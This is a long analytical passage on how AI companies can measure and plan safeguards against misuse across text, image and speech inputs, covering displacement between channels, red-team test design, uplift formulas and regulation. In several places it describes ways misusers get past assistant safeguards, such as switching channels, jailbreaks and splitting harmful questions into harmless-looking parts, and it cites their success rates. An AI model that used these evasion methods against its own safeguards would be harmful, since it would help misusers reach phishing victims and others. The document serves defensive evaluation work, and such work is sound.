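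False alarms can also look like displacement. Suppose other channels receive a million harmless requests a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, which accounts for 500 of the 600 completions it flagged per week before the change. If ordinary use grows by 20%, false alarms rise to 600 and the total rises to 700 without any new misuse. Dividing by total requests doesn't solve the problem, because the rate of harmful completions falls whenever harmless use grows, even if the number of victims stays the same. Guerette notes that calculating the total net effect requires counts.

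The company also needs to know the classifier's error rates for each channel. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful completions that follow pictures and 60% of those that follow speech, 100 completions that move from pictures to speech will appear as 90 fewer detections after pictures and 60 more after speech. The company would conclude that it had prevented 30 harmful completions when it had prevented none. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) applied one set of classifiers to text and voice conversations and found that the assistant's messages triggered them more often in text. Such a difference could come from the conversations or from the classifiers, so human reviewers would have to check a sample from each channel to find out which.

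The company shouldn't count misuse with the filter it has just introduced. In Camden, recorded drug crime in the target area rose by 81% during the patrols, partly because police usually record drug crime only when they detect it themselves. A new image filter could similarly find misuse that nobody had noticed. Pinterest uses the risk scores from its enforcement models only to pick items for review, and a separate model labels them. Items with higher scores are more likely to be picked, so the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight, which keeps the estimate comparable when the enforcement rules change. Pinterest can break down one daily sample by country or part of the site, and an AI company could break down its own sample by input channel.

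Some misuse will escape any classifier. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026), a study of people who mistreat chatbots, found that attempts to override a model's rules often contain nothing toxic, so a content classifier misses them. Checking answers as well as requests should help, but a task split into harmless pieces can still look innocent. The correction covers only what human reviewers recognise as harmful. If misusers learn to disguise requests after the image channel closes, undetected misuse may rise while the recorded total falls.

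These measurements are practical for a large company. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review, and Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. *Wink* (2026), a paper about errors by coding agents, describes classifiers that ran on 10% of daily traffic, with 42,920 earlier sessions as a baseline. However, neither system measures displacement between the channels of an assistant.

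### People who leave

In the first worked example, the company prevented 200 harmful completions a week in its own assistant. If 200 a week reappeared on other companies' models, which its logs don't cover, and did the same harm, the net effect would be zero. The company can at least check what the accounts that had misused pictures did afterwards. If an account keeps making harmless requests but no harmful ones, its owner may have given up or may now do the harmful part elsewhere. If an account stops all activity, its owner is more likely to have left, but that is still a guess.

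Companies could learn more by sharing weekly counts of harmful use by channel, provided that they agreed on what counts as harmful and corrected for their classifiers' errors. A rise at one company just after another hardened its image channel would suggest displacement, especially if this happened after several such changes. Shared counts would still miss misuse of models that people run on their own computers, so researchers may have to ask misusers about it. Ratcliffe and Breen note that many people whom researchers interviewed in Jersey City's drug and prostitution markets were reluctant to start again in another location.

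Linking accounts and following people between channels also creates a privacy risk. The records would include voices, photographs and private questions from people who have done nothing wrong, and a false link could tie one person to another's misuse. But the calculation requires only totals, so a company could label a sample inside its own systems, replace account names with random codes, and delete the codes after the study. It could share only weekly counts large enough that nobody could identify a person from them.

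### What outside researchers can obtain

Outsiders can test a model's channels, read public forums and collect an AI account's public replies on a social network. They can also compare trends on different sites, as the synthetic control study of deepfake forums did. But they cannot calculate the quotient for an assistant whose conversations are private, because they would need data on harmful requests by channel for the same accounts before and after a known change. System cards don't provide this data, because they mainly report how models respond to test requests. User reports are of little use when the misuser is the only person who sees the answer.

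European law may give researchers more access to data. On 31 August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its duties include data access, risk assessments and independent audits. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's total. A fraudster who uploads a photographed request for a phishing email may never use search. OpenAI also has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

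Researchers who get access should ask for weekly counts of attempts and harmful completions by channel, the classifier's error rates in each channel, and the dates when safeguards changed for each group of accounts. With these data, they could calculate the net effect within one assistant without reading any conversations.

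## What should a test of a defence report?

Usage records show what a safeguard did after its release, but before release a company has only tests. These usually report the attack success rate for the hardened channel, which doesn't show how far total misuse will fall.

### One change, five results

Suppose harmful requests to an assistant succeed 10% of the time as text, 40% as images and 20% as speech. Of every 100 attempts, 70 use text, 20 use images and 10 use speech. The company then hardens the image channel until only 5% of image attempts succeed.

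| What the figure covers | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image channel alone | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| All attempts, if nobody switches | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| All attempts, if every image user moves to speech | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| An attacker who always picks the weakest channel | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| The same attacker, if speech had also stood at 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The second and third rows weight each channel by its share of attempts. Before the change, 17 in 100 attempts succeed: 7 typed, 8 with pictures and 2 spoken. If nobody switches, successes through pictures fall from 8 to 1. If all 20 picture attempts move to speech, 4 of them succeed. Both rows assume that misusers make as many attempts as before, that people who switch to speech succeed as often as those already using it, and that hardening pictures leaves the other channels unchanged. The figures measure harm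 only if every success also does equal damage.

The last two rows describe an attacker who knows all three rates and sends everything through the weakest channel, so the shares of attempts don't matter. Against this attacker, the company gains nothing by lowering the image rate below 20%, because speech is then the weakest channel.

For someone who tries each request in every channel until one works, the effect of the defence depends on how often the same requests work in more than one channel. If every request that works in a better-defended channel also works in the less-defended ones, this person's success rate falls from 40% to 20%. If success in one channel is independent of success in the others, it falls from 57% to 32%. If no request works in more than one channel, it falls from 70% to 35%. A company that tests each channel with different requests cannot tell which case applies.

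The overall success rate can also mislead. If all the image users give up, 9 of the remaining 80 attempts succeed, or 11%. In the second row, where the image users carry on and mostly fail, the rate is only 10%, but there is one more success. A company should therefore report expected successes per 100 original attempts.

### From success rates to harm

The earlier formula for total harm is enough for common misuse such as phishing, but it works badly for rare, severe harms, where a single project may take months and hundreds of requests. For these harms, Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards, then ask how many people would spend that much time.

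Experts write a representative set of harmful requests for one route to harm. A red team then tries to get them fulfilled, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a version without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer then adds the time lost to account bans. A separate red team estimates this time by looking for ways to evade the identity checks on new accounts. Combining the curves gives $E(r)$, the time it takes to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

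The experts also estimate the number of people who attempt the harm each year ($a$), the damage from each success ($D$), the distribution of time that people are willing to spend ($f_T$), and the chance $p(t)$ that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. The expected harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without it. The difference is the uplift:

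$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

(The paper's formula for the second term contains the success curve of the unguarded assistant, apparently a misprint.)

The red team's results enter through $p(t)$. If a misuser makes $Q$ requests a week, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards delay the same progress by $E(r)$:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

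Suppose 100 people a year start a harmful project that takes 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant and 40 weeks without one. Anyone who works on it for long enough has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who quits earlier fails.

| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Expected successes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 5 | 0.5 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
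| Safeguards before the image channel is hardened | 15 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| After hardening, testers confined to pictures | 30 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| After hardening, testers free to use speech | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Testers restricted to pictures would conclude that hardening cut the uplift by 72%, while testers allowed to switch modalities would find a cut of 40%. The second figure is the better estimate if misusers can also switch.

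### Where the choice of channel enters

Clymer and colleagues don't discuss input channels, but they let red teamers submit any input they like, which would include pictures and speech if the assistant accepts them. The choice of channel therefore affects $E(r)$ first. Let $e_{i,c}$ be the time it takes to get request $i$ fulfilled through channel $c$. Leaving aside the time spent finding the best channel,

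$$\sum_i \min_c e_{i,c} \;\le\; \min_c \sum_i e_{i,c}$$

A tester who picks the easiest channel for each request can take less time than one who stays in the best single channel. If one request takes one hour as a picture and five as speech, and another takes five hours as a picture and one as speech, either channel alone takes six hours, but a tester who switches between them needs only two. A company therefore can't test each channel separately and use the lowest total. Requests that combine channels may take even less time.

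Some help depends on a particular channel, such as advice about a photograph of equipment that isn't working, and the test will miss it if the experts write only requests that someone could type. A red teamer banned for harmful pictures would also lose access to speech on the same account, so the time added for a ban should count against the tester's whole session, whichever channel led to the ban.

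Displacement to other companies' products affects $R_{\text{none}}$, because a world without this assistant still contains its rivals. If a rival's speech channel is undefended, $R_{\text{none}}$ is high and the uplift is low. The uplift is a reasonable measure for one company's decision but misleading for the whole industry. If two companies sell equally weak assistants, both will report an uplift near zero, because removing either one would change little, even though people misuse both. A regulator would want to know $R_{\text{post}}$ as well as the uplift.

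The model also assumes that misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but spend more time on evasion. This assumption allows for misusers who switch channels, but not for those who leave for another product. If evasion added 50 weeks in the example, the project would take 60 weeks with the assistant and 40 without it, and the formula would give a negative uplift. A real misuser would stop using the assistant, so the uplift should never fall below zero.

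Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. It would therefore suit a months-long weapons project better than a fraudster who needs one phishing email. Even for the weapons project, the result depends heavily on expert judgement of how long people are willing to keep trying. In the example, if 20 people instead of 12 kept trying for 30 weeks, the test confined to pictures would give the same uplift as the unrestricted one.

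### Uplift over a weaker model

A simpler way to allow for other tools is to run the same tasks on one of them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share a weaker model without effective safeguards completes when asked directly.

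Easy tasks can't show much uplift. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a widely used test set, and most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. If a freely available model completes 80% of the tasks, a stronger model can add at most 20 percentage points. Brown and colleagues therefore kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that non-refusing strong models answered the same way. This left 50 of the 4,800 candidate biology questions.

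This selection makes the test sensitive but also raises the measured uplift. The weak models score badly because Brown and colleagues removed the questions those models could answer, so the result applies to hard tasks, not to misuse in general. The questions are also multiple-choice, so they measure knowledge more than practical help. Because they are text-only, someone would have to convert them into other modalities before using them to compare channels.

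Their results do show why testers need freedom to change method. The best of the four jailbreak methods they tried got correct answers from GPT-5 on 18.7% of the questions. Splitting each question into harmless-looking parts and using a weak model to combine the answers raised this to 50.6%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary jailbreak did slightly better than splitting (67.3% against 65.6%). A test limited to jailbreaks would have made GPT-5 look far safer than it was. In the same way, a test limited to pictures would overstate the safety of an assistant whose speech input is poorly defended.

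Hardening images cut the success rate from 40% to 20% for the attacker who always picks the weakest channel. If a downloaded model completes 15% of the same tasks, uplift falls from 25 points to 5. If it completes 30%, uplift falls from 10 points to zero, but the attacker can switch to the downloaded model, so their total success rate falls only from 40% to 30%.

### How to run the test

A company should start with one set of harmful requests and test each in every channel and in likely combinations, such as a harmless picture with a harmful typed instruction, or a request split between a picture and speech. Using the same requests throughout keeps differences in content from being mistaken for differences between channels. Pan and colleagues showed that this is practical by producing 24 versions of each request. Requests that make sense only with a picture have no typed version, so they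 need a separate score.

Testers should attack the finished product, with its filters, account rules and system prompt. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that testing the whole system does more to reduce real-world risk than testing the model alone. OpenAI runs the main jailbreak tests in its Astra card without the production safeguards, and says the tests measure only one layer of protection. Such tests are useful for judging the model's training, but they would not show the effect of adding an image filter.

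A test should use two groups of testers, one restricted to the hardened channel and the other free to use any channel or mixture. The first group's results show whether the hardening worked, and the second's show how much it helps against people who can switch channels. Clymer and colleagues recommend testers who are more skilled than the misusers they stand in for, who earn bonuses for success and who own no shares in the company. They also recommend giving testers whatever misusers have, including the internet, other AI models and money to buy jailbreaks.

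The company can also estimate the learning cost $s_j$ in the earlier condition for switching by recording how long each tester in the free group takes to find a working channel after the first refusal. It can't use the share of testers who switch to estimate the share of misusers who would, because it pays testers to persist.

Every tester needs the same budget of time, money and attempts, since more effort finds more weaknesses. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls to the strong model per task. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts would be 46%, and at 20% per attempt it would be 93%. Repeated attempts at one request are not independent, so the company has to measure the success rate over many attempts instead of calculating it. For its tests with automated attackers, OpenAI reports how often the model avoids giving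 unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, for different values of $n$, which is more informative than a single rate.

Each tester should have one budget of attempts to spend across all channels. Someone with twelve attempts and four channels could make three in each. If a company instead allows twelve in each channel and counts any success, testers who can use all four get 48 attempts. Budgets for automated attackers also need to keep up with what misusers can afford. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the computing limits in its tests of AI agents changed the agents' measured capability.

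The company should run the whole test on both the old version and the hardened one, using the same requests and the same judge. It should randomly assign different people to each version, because anyone who has already broken the old one has a head start on the new one. Both groups should start with the same list of known jailbreaks.

A comparison over time can also mislead if the company chooses test requests because they succeeded against the old version. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that those models are therefore expected to score lower. Suppose each harmful picture has a 40% chance of succeeding on each try. If a company keeps only the pictures that worked and tries them again on an unchanged model, the success rate will fall from 100% to about 40%, which looks like a 60% improvement. OpenAI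 guards against a different problem, training to the test, by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data. An image filter needs a similar check with styles of picture that its developers have not seen.

The test also needs harmless requests in every channel, matched in the same way. A company could bring the success rate of image attacks to zero by blocking all pictures, and only the harmless requests would show how much less useful the system had become. OpenAI plots Astra's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, which shows this kind of trade-off. A separate plot for each channel would show whether protecting everyone else makes the system less helpful to people who depend on pictures or speech.

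With made-up figures, the results might look like this:

| Part of the test | Harmful requests fulfilled, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10% → 10% | 1% → 1% |
| Pictures | 40% → 5% | 2% → 6% |
| Speech | 20% → 20% | 1% → 1% |
| Pictures with speech | 45% → 25% | 2% → 5% |
| Testers free to choose, eight hours each | 60% → 40% | – |

The image channel improved by 88%, but testers free to use any channel still got two thirds as many requests fulfilled as before, and the assistant refused three times as many harmless pictures. The first four rows come from single attempts, while the last row allows repeated attempts, which is why these testers did better than you would expect from the results for any single channel.

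Each figure needs a margin of error. If 10 of 200 harmful pictures succeed, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were chosen. With ten testers, differences in skill may matter more, so the company should publish each tester's result as well as the average. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every channel, as with records of use.

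### Separate scores or one total?

There is a good case for keeping a score for each channel. If the overall success rate of attacks rises from 10% to 12%, engineers need to know whether the image filter or the speech training failed, which the total doesn't show. Separate scores are also quick to produce, because a program can send thousands of prepared requests to each new version overnight, while skilled human testers need days or weeks. The scores also don't depend on how people divide their attempts between channels, so the score for images stays comparable when voice becomes more popular.

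A critic could add that a total isn't a measurement, because it depends on a switching rate that nobody has measured for AI misuse, and a company could choose the rate that makes its safeguard look best. This is a serious objection to publishing a single total, but separate scores require a guess too once somebody uses them to say how much misuse has fallen. Reading the 88% as a fall in misuse assumes that every misuser used pictures and that none will switch. Even if nobody switches, misuse in the opening example falls by only 41%.

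The company can instead report a range and say which assumption produces each end. If a share $q$ of the picture attempts moves to speech and the rest stay, the expected number of successes per 100 attempts is

$$10 + 3q$$

The number of successes lies between 10 and 13, compared with 17 before, so hardening helps whatever the value of $q$, provided that the number of attempts doesn't grow and the success rate through speech stays at 20%. If people can instead switch to a downloaded model that fulfils 90% of harmful requests with answers of the same quality, the number of successes is $10 + 17q$. This runs from 10 to 27 and passes the original 17 when 41% of picture attempts have moved. Whether the safeguard reduces harm then depends on the switching rate, so the company would have good reason to pay for better evidence about it, for instance from a staggered release.

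A range can be so wide that it's useless, and a company that always plans for the worst end may block a lot of legitimate use for little benefit. Clymer and colleagues similarly think that overly cautious safety estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A sensible compromise is to run separate scores on every version, and to run the more expensive test with free testers before major releases and large changes to a safeguard. A new jailbreak for a neighbouring channel would also justify repeating the test with free testers, since it could suddenly change the result.

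### What institutes and companies require

The UK's AI Security Institute recommends practices but doesn't impose them. Besides the requirements described earlier, it asks developers to name the misusers they expect, gather evidence that their safeguards work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. It wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. Its summary of these principles doesn't mention comparing input channels or estimating displacement. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute measures the strength of safeguards in its own tests by how long its testers need to get past them, which is close to the approach of Clymer and colleagues. In October 2026 it set out which technical practices it considers most urgent for leading developers and how it will work with industry to develop them, so British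 guidance is still changing.

The European Union comes closer to a rule about channels. Its Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits companies that sign it to evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". These companies must at least match the ability of relevant misusers to get results out of the model, test their safeguards under attack, and compare the risk with and without those safeguards. Testers limited to pictures could hardly match a misuser who can switch to speech, so these commitments arguably require companies to let testers choose their channel. But the chapter doesn't explicitly require matched requests across channels or an estimate of switching.

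The chapter names four severe risks that companies must always assess: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Ordinary phishing would probably fall outside them. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

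METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published their own policies for severe risks, including evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Their published results for ordinary misuse are less complete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports text and image safety separately, which is more informative than a single total. But it gives only the changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.10 percentage points for text and 0.33 points in the opposite direction for images. Without the starting values, readers can't tell which channel is weaker. Speech is harder still to compare because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists its audio models separately from Gemini 4 Argon, its general model of October 2026.

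## Is it worth hardening one channel on its own?

It is usually worth hardening an assistant's least safe channel until it is about as safe as the second least safe. Whether to go further depends on how many misusers switch channels and how much damage a single successful misuse can do. Security researchers disagree about the value of partial protection, largely because they have different attackers in mind.

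### As safe as the weakest channel

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) quotes several versions of the view that defenders must block every route. Schneider writes that "a secure system must defend against all possible attacks", and a popular textbook tells defenders to expect an intruder to use any available means. On this view, if a company cuts the success rate of picture attacks from 40% to 5% but leaves speech attacks at 20%, attackers can still succeed 20% of the time by using speech. Managers who hear of an 88% improvement might also become overconfident and postpone work on speech or release a more capable model too soon.

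*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes how American customs officials arranged to screen containers at the foreign ports that ship 80% of the containers entering the country. Bier points out that this may achieve nothing if attackers can use the ports that ship the other 20%. A paper on terrorism recommended by the security writer Schneier (2008) argues that protection makes sense only if defenders can protect a whole class of targets and if losing one would do great damage. An AI assistant has only a few channels, so a company can realistically protect them all.

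Herley thinks the "block everything" view is wrong for ordinary cybercrime. If anything short of complete protection were worthless, almost every security measure would be worthless on its own, and nobody could say which to adopt first. It would also be hard to explain why most internet users ignore most precautions and rarely come to harm. Herley accepts that hardly anyone holds the view so strictly, but objects that people qualify it vaguely, without saying when it stops applying.

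### Deterrence and time

Supporters of partial protection expect some attackers to give up when an attack becomes more expensive. According to Herley, criminals who want money continue only if they expect to gain more than the attack costs them, and the gains are often small. The owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) applies the same reasoning to attacks on many people at once. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth.

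This reasoning is weaker for AI misuse. Herley notes that even if there were two million cybercriminals, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users would never face a persistent attacker. But everyone who wants to misuse an AI assistant attacks the same target. And while guessing a dog's name opens at most one person's account, a jailbreak may work for thousands of requests. Hardening therefore deters large-scale misusers mainly if the company keeps blocking new jailbreaks, so that misusers have to keep finding new ones.

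The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues are mainly concerned with novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Safeguards that take novices enough time to bypass can reduce harm even if an expert could eventually bypass them.

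A defender can also save money by waiting to see which weakness attackers use. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a defender who faces 25 possible attacks but is unsure which is cheapest for the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, if it is profitable. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to choose every defence at the start chose 12 and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later started with 9 and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earned a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first defender.

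By this reasoning, a company could harden the image channel now and leave speech until people start misusing it. But Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses. When an assistant writes a phishing email, the victim bears most of the loss, so waiting may save the company money at other people's expense.

### When the attacker chooses the target

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) analyse an attacker who sees how a defender has divided its resources between two targets and then attacks one. An attack on target $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, is worth $a_i$ to the attacker if it succeeds, and costs the defender $d_i$. The attacker picks the target with the larger $a_i p_i$. The defender doesn't know $a_1$ and $a_2$, but has an idea of how likely different values are, and tries to minimise

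$$\sum_i \Pr(\text{attack on } i)\; p_i\, d_i$$

Protecting target 1 lowers $p_1$ but makes an attack on target 2 more likely, so a target can be "too secure". Bier explains that a defender who cannot improve a badly protected target may do better to throw resources away than to use them on one that is already very safe.

For example, suppose 100 misusers make one attempt each, and 40% of attempts succeed whether they use pictures or speech. Half of the misusers don't care which channel they use. The other half need help with photographs, so a success with pictures is worth three times as much to them as one with speech. At first, 40 people succeed, whichever channels they choose. If the company cuts the success rate for pictures to 20%, the photograph users stay with pictures, because three times 20% is more than 40%. Ten of them succeed, as do 20 of the others, who use speech, for a total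 of 30. If the company cuts the rate for pictures to 10%, everyone uses speech and 40 people succeed again.

Hardening one channel does damage if it sends people to a more dangerous one. This is unlikely for phishing, because the email is equally useful whichever channel produced it. The fraudster would already have moved to speech when the success rate for pictures fell below 40%, so protecting pictures further would neither help nor do harm.

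The example also assumes nobody gives up. Bier and colleagues add a term $K$ for what the attacker sacrifices by attacking, so the attacker attacks only if $a_i p_i$ exceeds $K$, much like the earlier condition for switching. If the photograph users gave up at 10% instead of moving to speech, only 20 people would succeed. But a higher $K$ doesn't always justify more protection, because once attacks are rare, there are few left to prevent.

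*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models attackers who choose how much effort to make. More protection can lead them to make less effort, because an attack is less profitable, or more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success. A fraudster who needs one phishing email has to make 2.5 requests on average if 40% succeed, and 20 if 5% succeed. At the lower rate, some fraudsters would give up and others would make eight times as many requests.

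In the model, separate defenders spend more in total than a single one would, because each gains by pushing attacks onto the others. This could happen within a company if the image and speech teams each had to reduce misuse of their own channel. AI companies as a group seem more likely to spend too little, because they bear little of the damage from phishing, whereas each defender in the model bears the damage from attacks on its own target.

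Bier and colleagues also find that the defender does better if the attacker can see the defences, because visible protection steers attacks away from the most valuable targets. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows its own weak points better than the attacker does. This defender faces a dilemma, because adding protection to a weak point may reveal it. The dilemma matters less for an AI assistant, since anyone can test a channel in seconds.

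### How to spend three units of effort

The best way to divide a limited budget depends on whether the threat responds to the defences. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that a defender facing chance events should concentrate resources where they have the most impact, while one facing an adversary should spread them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Misusers who never switch channels are like a chance event, because the company's defences don't affect which channel they use.

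In the earlier example, harmful requests to the assistant succeed 10% of the time as text, 40% as images and 20% as speech. Of every 100 attempts, 70 use text, 20 images and 10 speech. The company has three units of effort, and each unit halves the success rate in one channel.

| Where the effort goes | Text | Images | Speech | Overall success if nobody switches | Success if everyone uses the weakest channel |
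|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 40% | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| Three units on images | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Two on images, one on speech | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two on images, one on text | 5% | 10% | 20% | 7.5% | 20% |

If nobody switches channels, the company should put each unit where it prevents the most successes. The first unit on images prevents 4 successes per 100 attempts and the second prevents 2. A unit on text prevents 3.5, because so many people use text, and a unit on speech prevents 1. The best plan for three units is therefore two on images and one on text.

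If people always use the weakest channel, work on images alone stops helping after the first unit, because images and speech are then equally weak. To bring the rate down to 10%, the company has to do one more unit of work on images and one on speech.

Spending all three units on images is a poor choice in both cases. If nobody switches, it does no better than the plan that includes speech, and if everyone does, it does half as well. But the two better plans both spend two units on images, so the company can spend those two first, before it knows how misusers will react.

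If only some misusers adapt, which plan is better depends on their share of the attempts. Let $s$ be the share of attempts by people who always use the weakest channel, and suppose the other attempts are divided between channels as before. Then $7.5 + 12.5s$ of every 100 attempts succeed under the plan that includes text, and 10 succeed under the plan that includes speech for any $s$. The plan with text is better only if $s$ is below 20%.

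Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made a similar comparison for terrorism, using 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. As in the example above, each unit of spending cut an attack's chance of success by a fixed proportion. Adaptive attackers looked for the largest expected damage, while non-adaptive attackers attacked the most valuable cities however well defended they were. In the main analysis, planning for adaptive attackers was at least as good as planning for non-adaptive ones as long as at most 73% of attackers were non-adaptive. With other budgets, this limit was always above 58%.

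Shan and Zhuang conclude that it is safer to overestimate attackers' ability to adapt than to underestimate it. That is reasonable when a company knows nothing about its attackers, but it may have records showing that most misuse comes from people who never switch. It should count attempts as well as people, because in the earlier example of 90 casual misusers and ten persistent ones, the persistent ones made 82% of the picture requests.

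The size of the gap between channels matters too. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time through text and speech and 40% through images, the company could spend two units on images alone and bring every channel to 10%. Some real gaps are about this large. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time in tasks that produce text and 33% in tasks that produce images. Halving the image rate twice would bring it about level with text. But these rates are for outputs rather than inputs. Someone who wants a fake photograph can't easily use text instead, so it would be worth reducing the image rate even further.

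A safeguard that covers every channel can be better than any of these plans. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models this choice for physical targets. Suppose a filter on the assistant's answers halved all three success rates. The overall rate would fall to 8.5% if nobody switched and to 20% if everyone used the weakest channel. Even if the filter used all three units, it would be a better use of them than hardening images alone.

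### Casual abuse and mass harm

For high-volume casual abuse, such as fake product reviews, the plan with text is usually better. The harm comes from the total number of successes, and many of the people involved probably won't try another channel. The company will also see enough misuse to tell whether it chose wrong. If speech misuse starts to rise, it can put the next unit into speech, and the damage in the meantime is limited. But a program can try every channel with almost no extra effort, so if programs make more than a fifth of the attempts, the plan with speech is better.

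Attempts at mass harm, such as with a biological weapon, are rare, but one success could be a disaster. The people who make them are probably more determined than someone who writes fake reviews. The company has too few cases to estimate which channels they use, and it can't wait for a successful attack to reveal a weakness. It should therefore plan for attackers who find the weakest channel.

Suppose five groups a year each need one dangerous answer and make one attempt through the weakest channel. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 67% when attempts through speech have a 20% success rate, and 41% when the rate is 10% for every channel. The plan that includes speech is clearly better, but 41% is still far too high, and repeated attempts would raise it. Herley accepts that trying to block every attack is appropriate where a failure would be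 very serious.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer doesn't release an assistant if the estimated risk is above a fixed threshold. If the risk approaches the threshold after release, the developer fixes the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. A company could apply the same rule to a single channel and hold back speech input on its most capable model until the protection is good enough. This would be hard on people who depend on speech, so the company should do it only when the potential harm is very large.

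### Misuse on private computers

Someone who gives up on the assistant may download a model and run it at home, where no company can refuse or record the request. Bier and colleagues' results suggest that defenders can't prevent this by protecting every alternative, because as the number of equally attractive targets grows, defending any of them eventually stops being worthwhile. While a company can protect three or four channels, nobody can add reliable safeguards to more than a million downloadable models.

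Whether this is a reason not to harden the assistant depends on how useful the private model is to the misuser. In the earlier calculation, where a downloaded model fulfilled 90% of harmful requests with equally good answers, hardening images to 5% backfired once more than 41% of the picture attempts had moved. Now suppose that each of the private model's answers does $x$ times as much harm as one from the assistant. If a share $q$ of the picture attempts moves, the harm from 100 original attempts, measured in successes on the assistant, is

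$$10 + (18x - 1)q$$

compared with 17 before hardening. If the private model's answers are half as harmful, the limit rises from 41% to 88%. If they are less than 44% as harmful, hardening reduces harm even if everyone leaves.

For phishing and fake reviews, $x$ is probably close to 1, since these tasks don't require a very capable model. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and downloadable models without safeguards were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests. For a difficult weapons project, a weaker model may be much less useful, which makes hardening the assistant more worthwhile. The benefit of hardening shrinks as downloadable models improve, so a company would have to repeat the comparison regularly.

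Losing sight of misusers is a separate drawback, and for mass harm it may be the more serious one. While someone keeps using the assistant, the company can notice a pattern of dangerous requests and report it to the police. It can no longer do so once that person moves to a private model. Leaving the image channel weak could keep such people where the company can watch them, but it would also give them real help in 40% of attempts. Honey pots, which computer security specialists use to waste attackers' time, avoid this problem because they only appear to contain valuable information. The company can get much of the same information about misusers by recording the requests it refuses and investigating the most serious cases before it bans the account.
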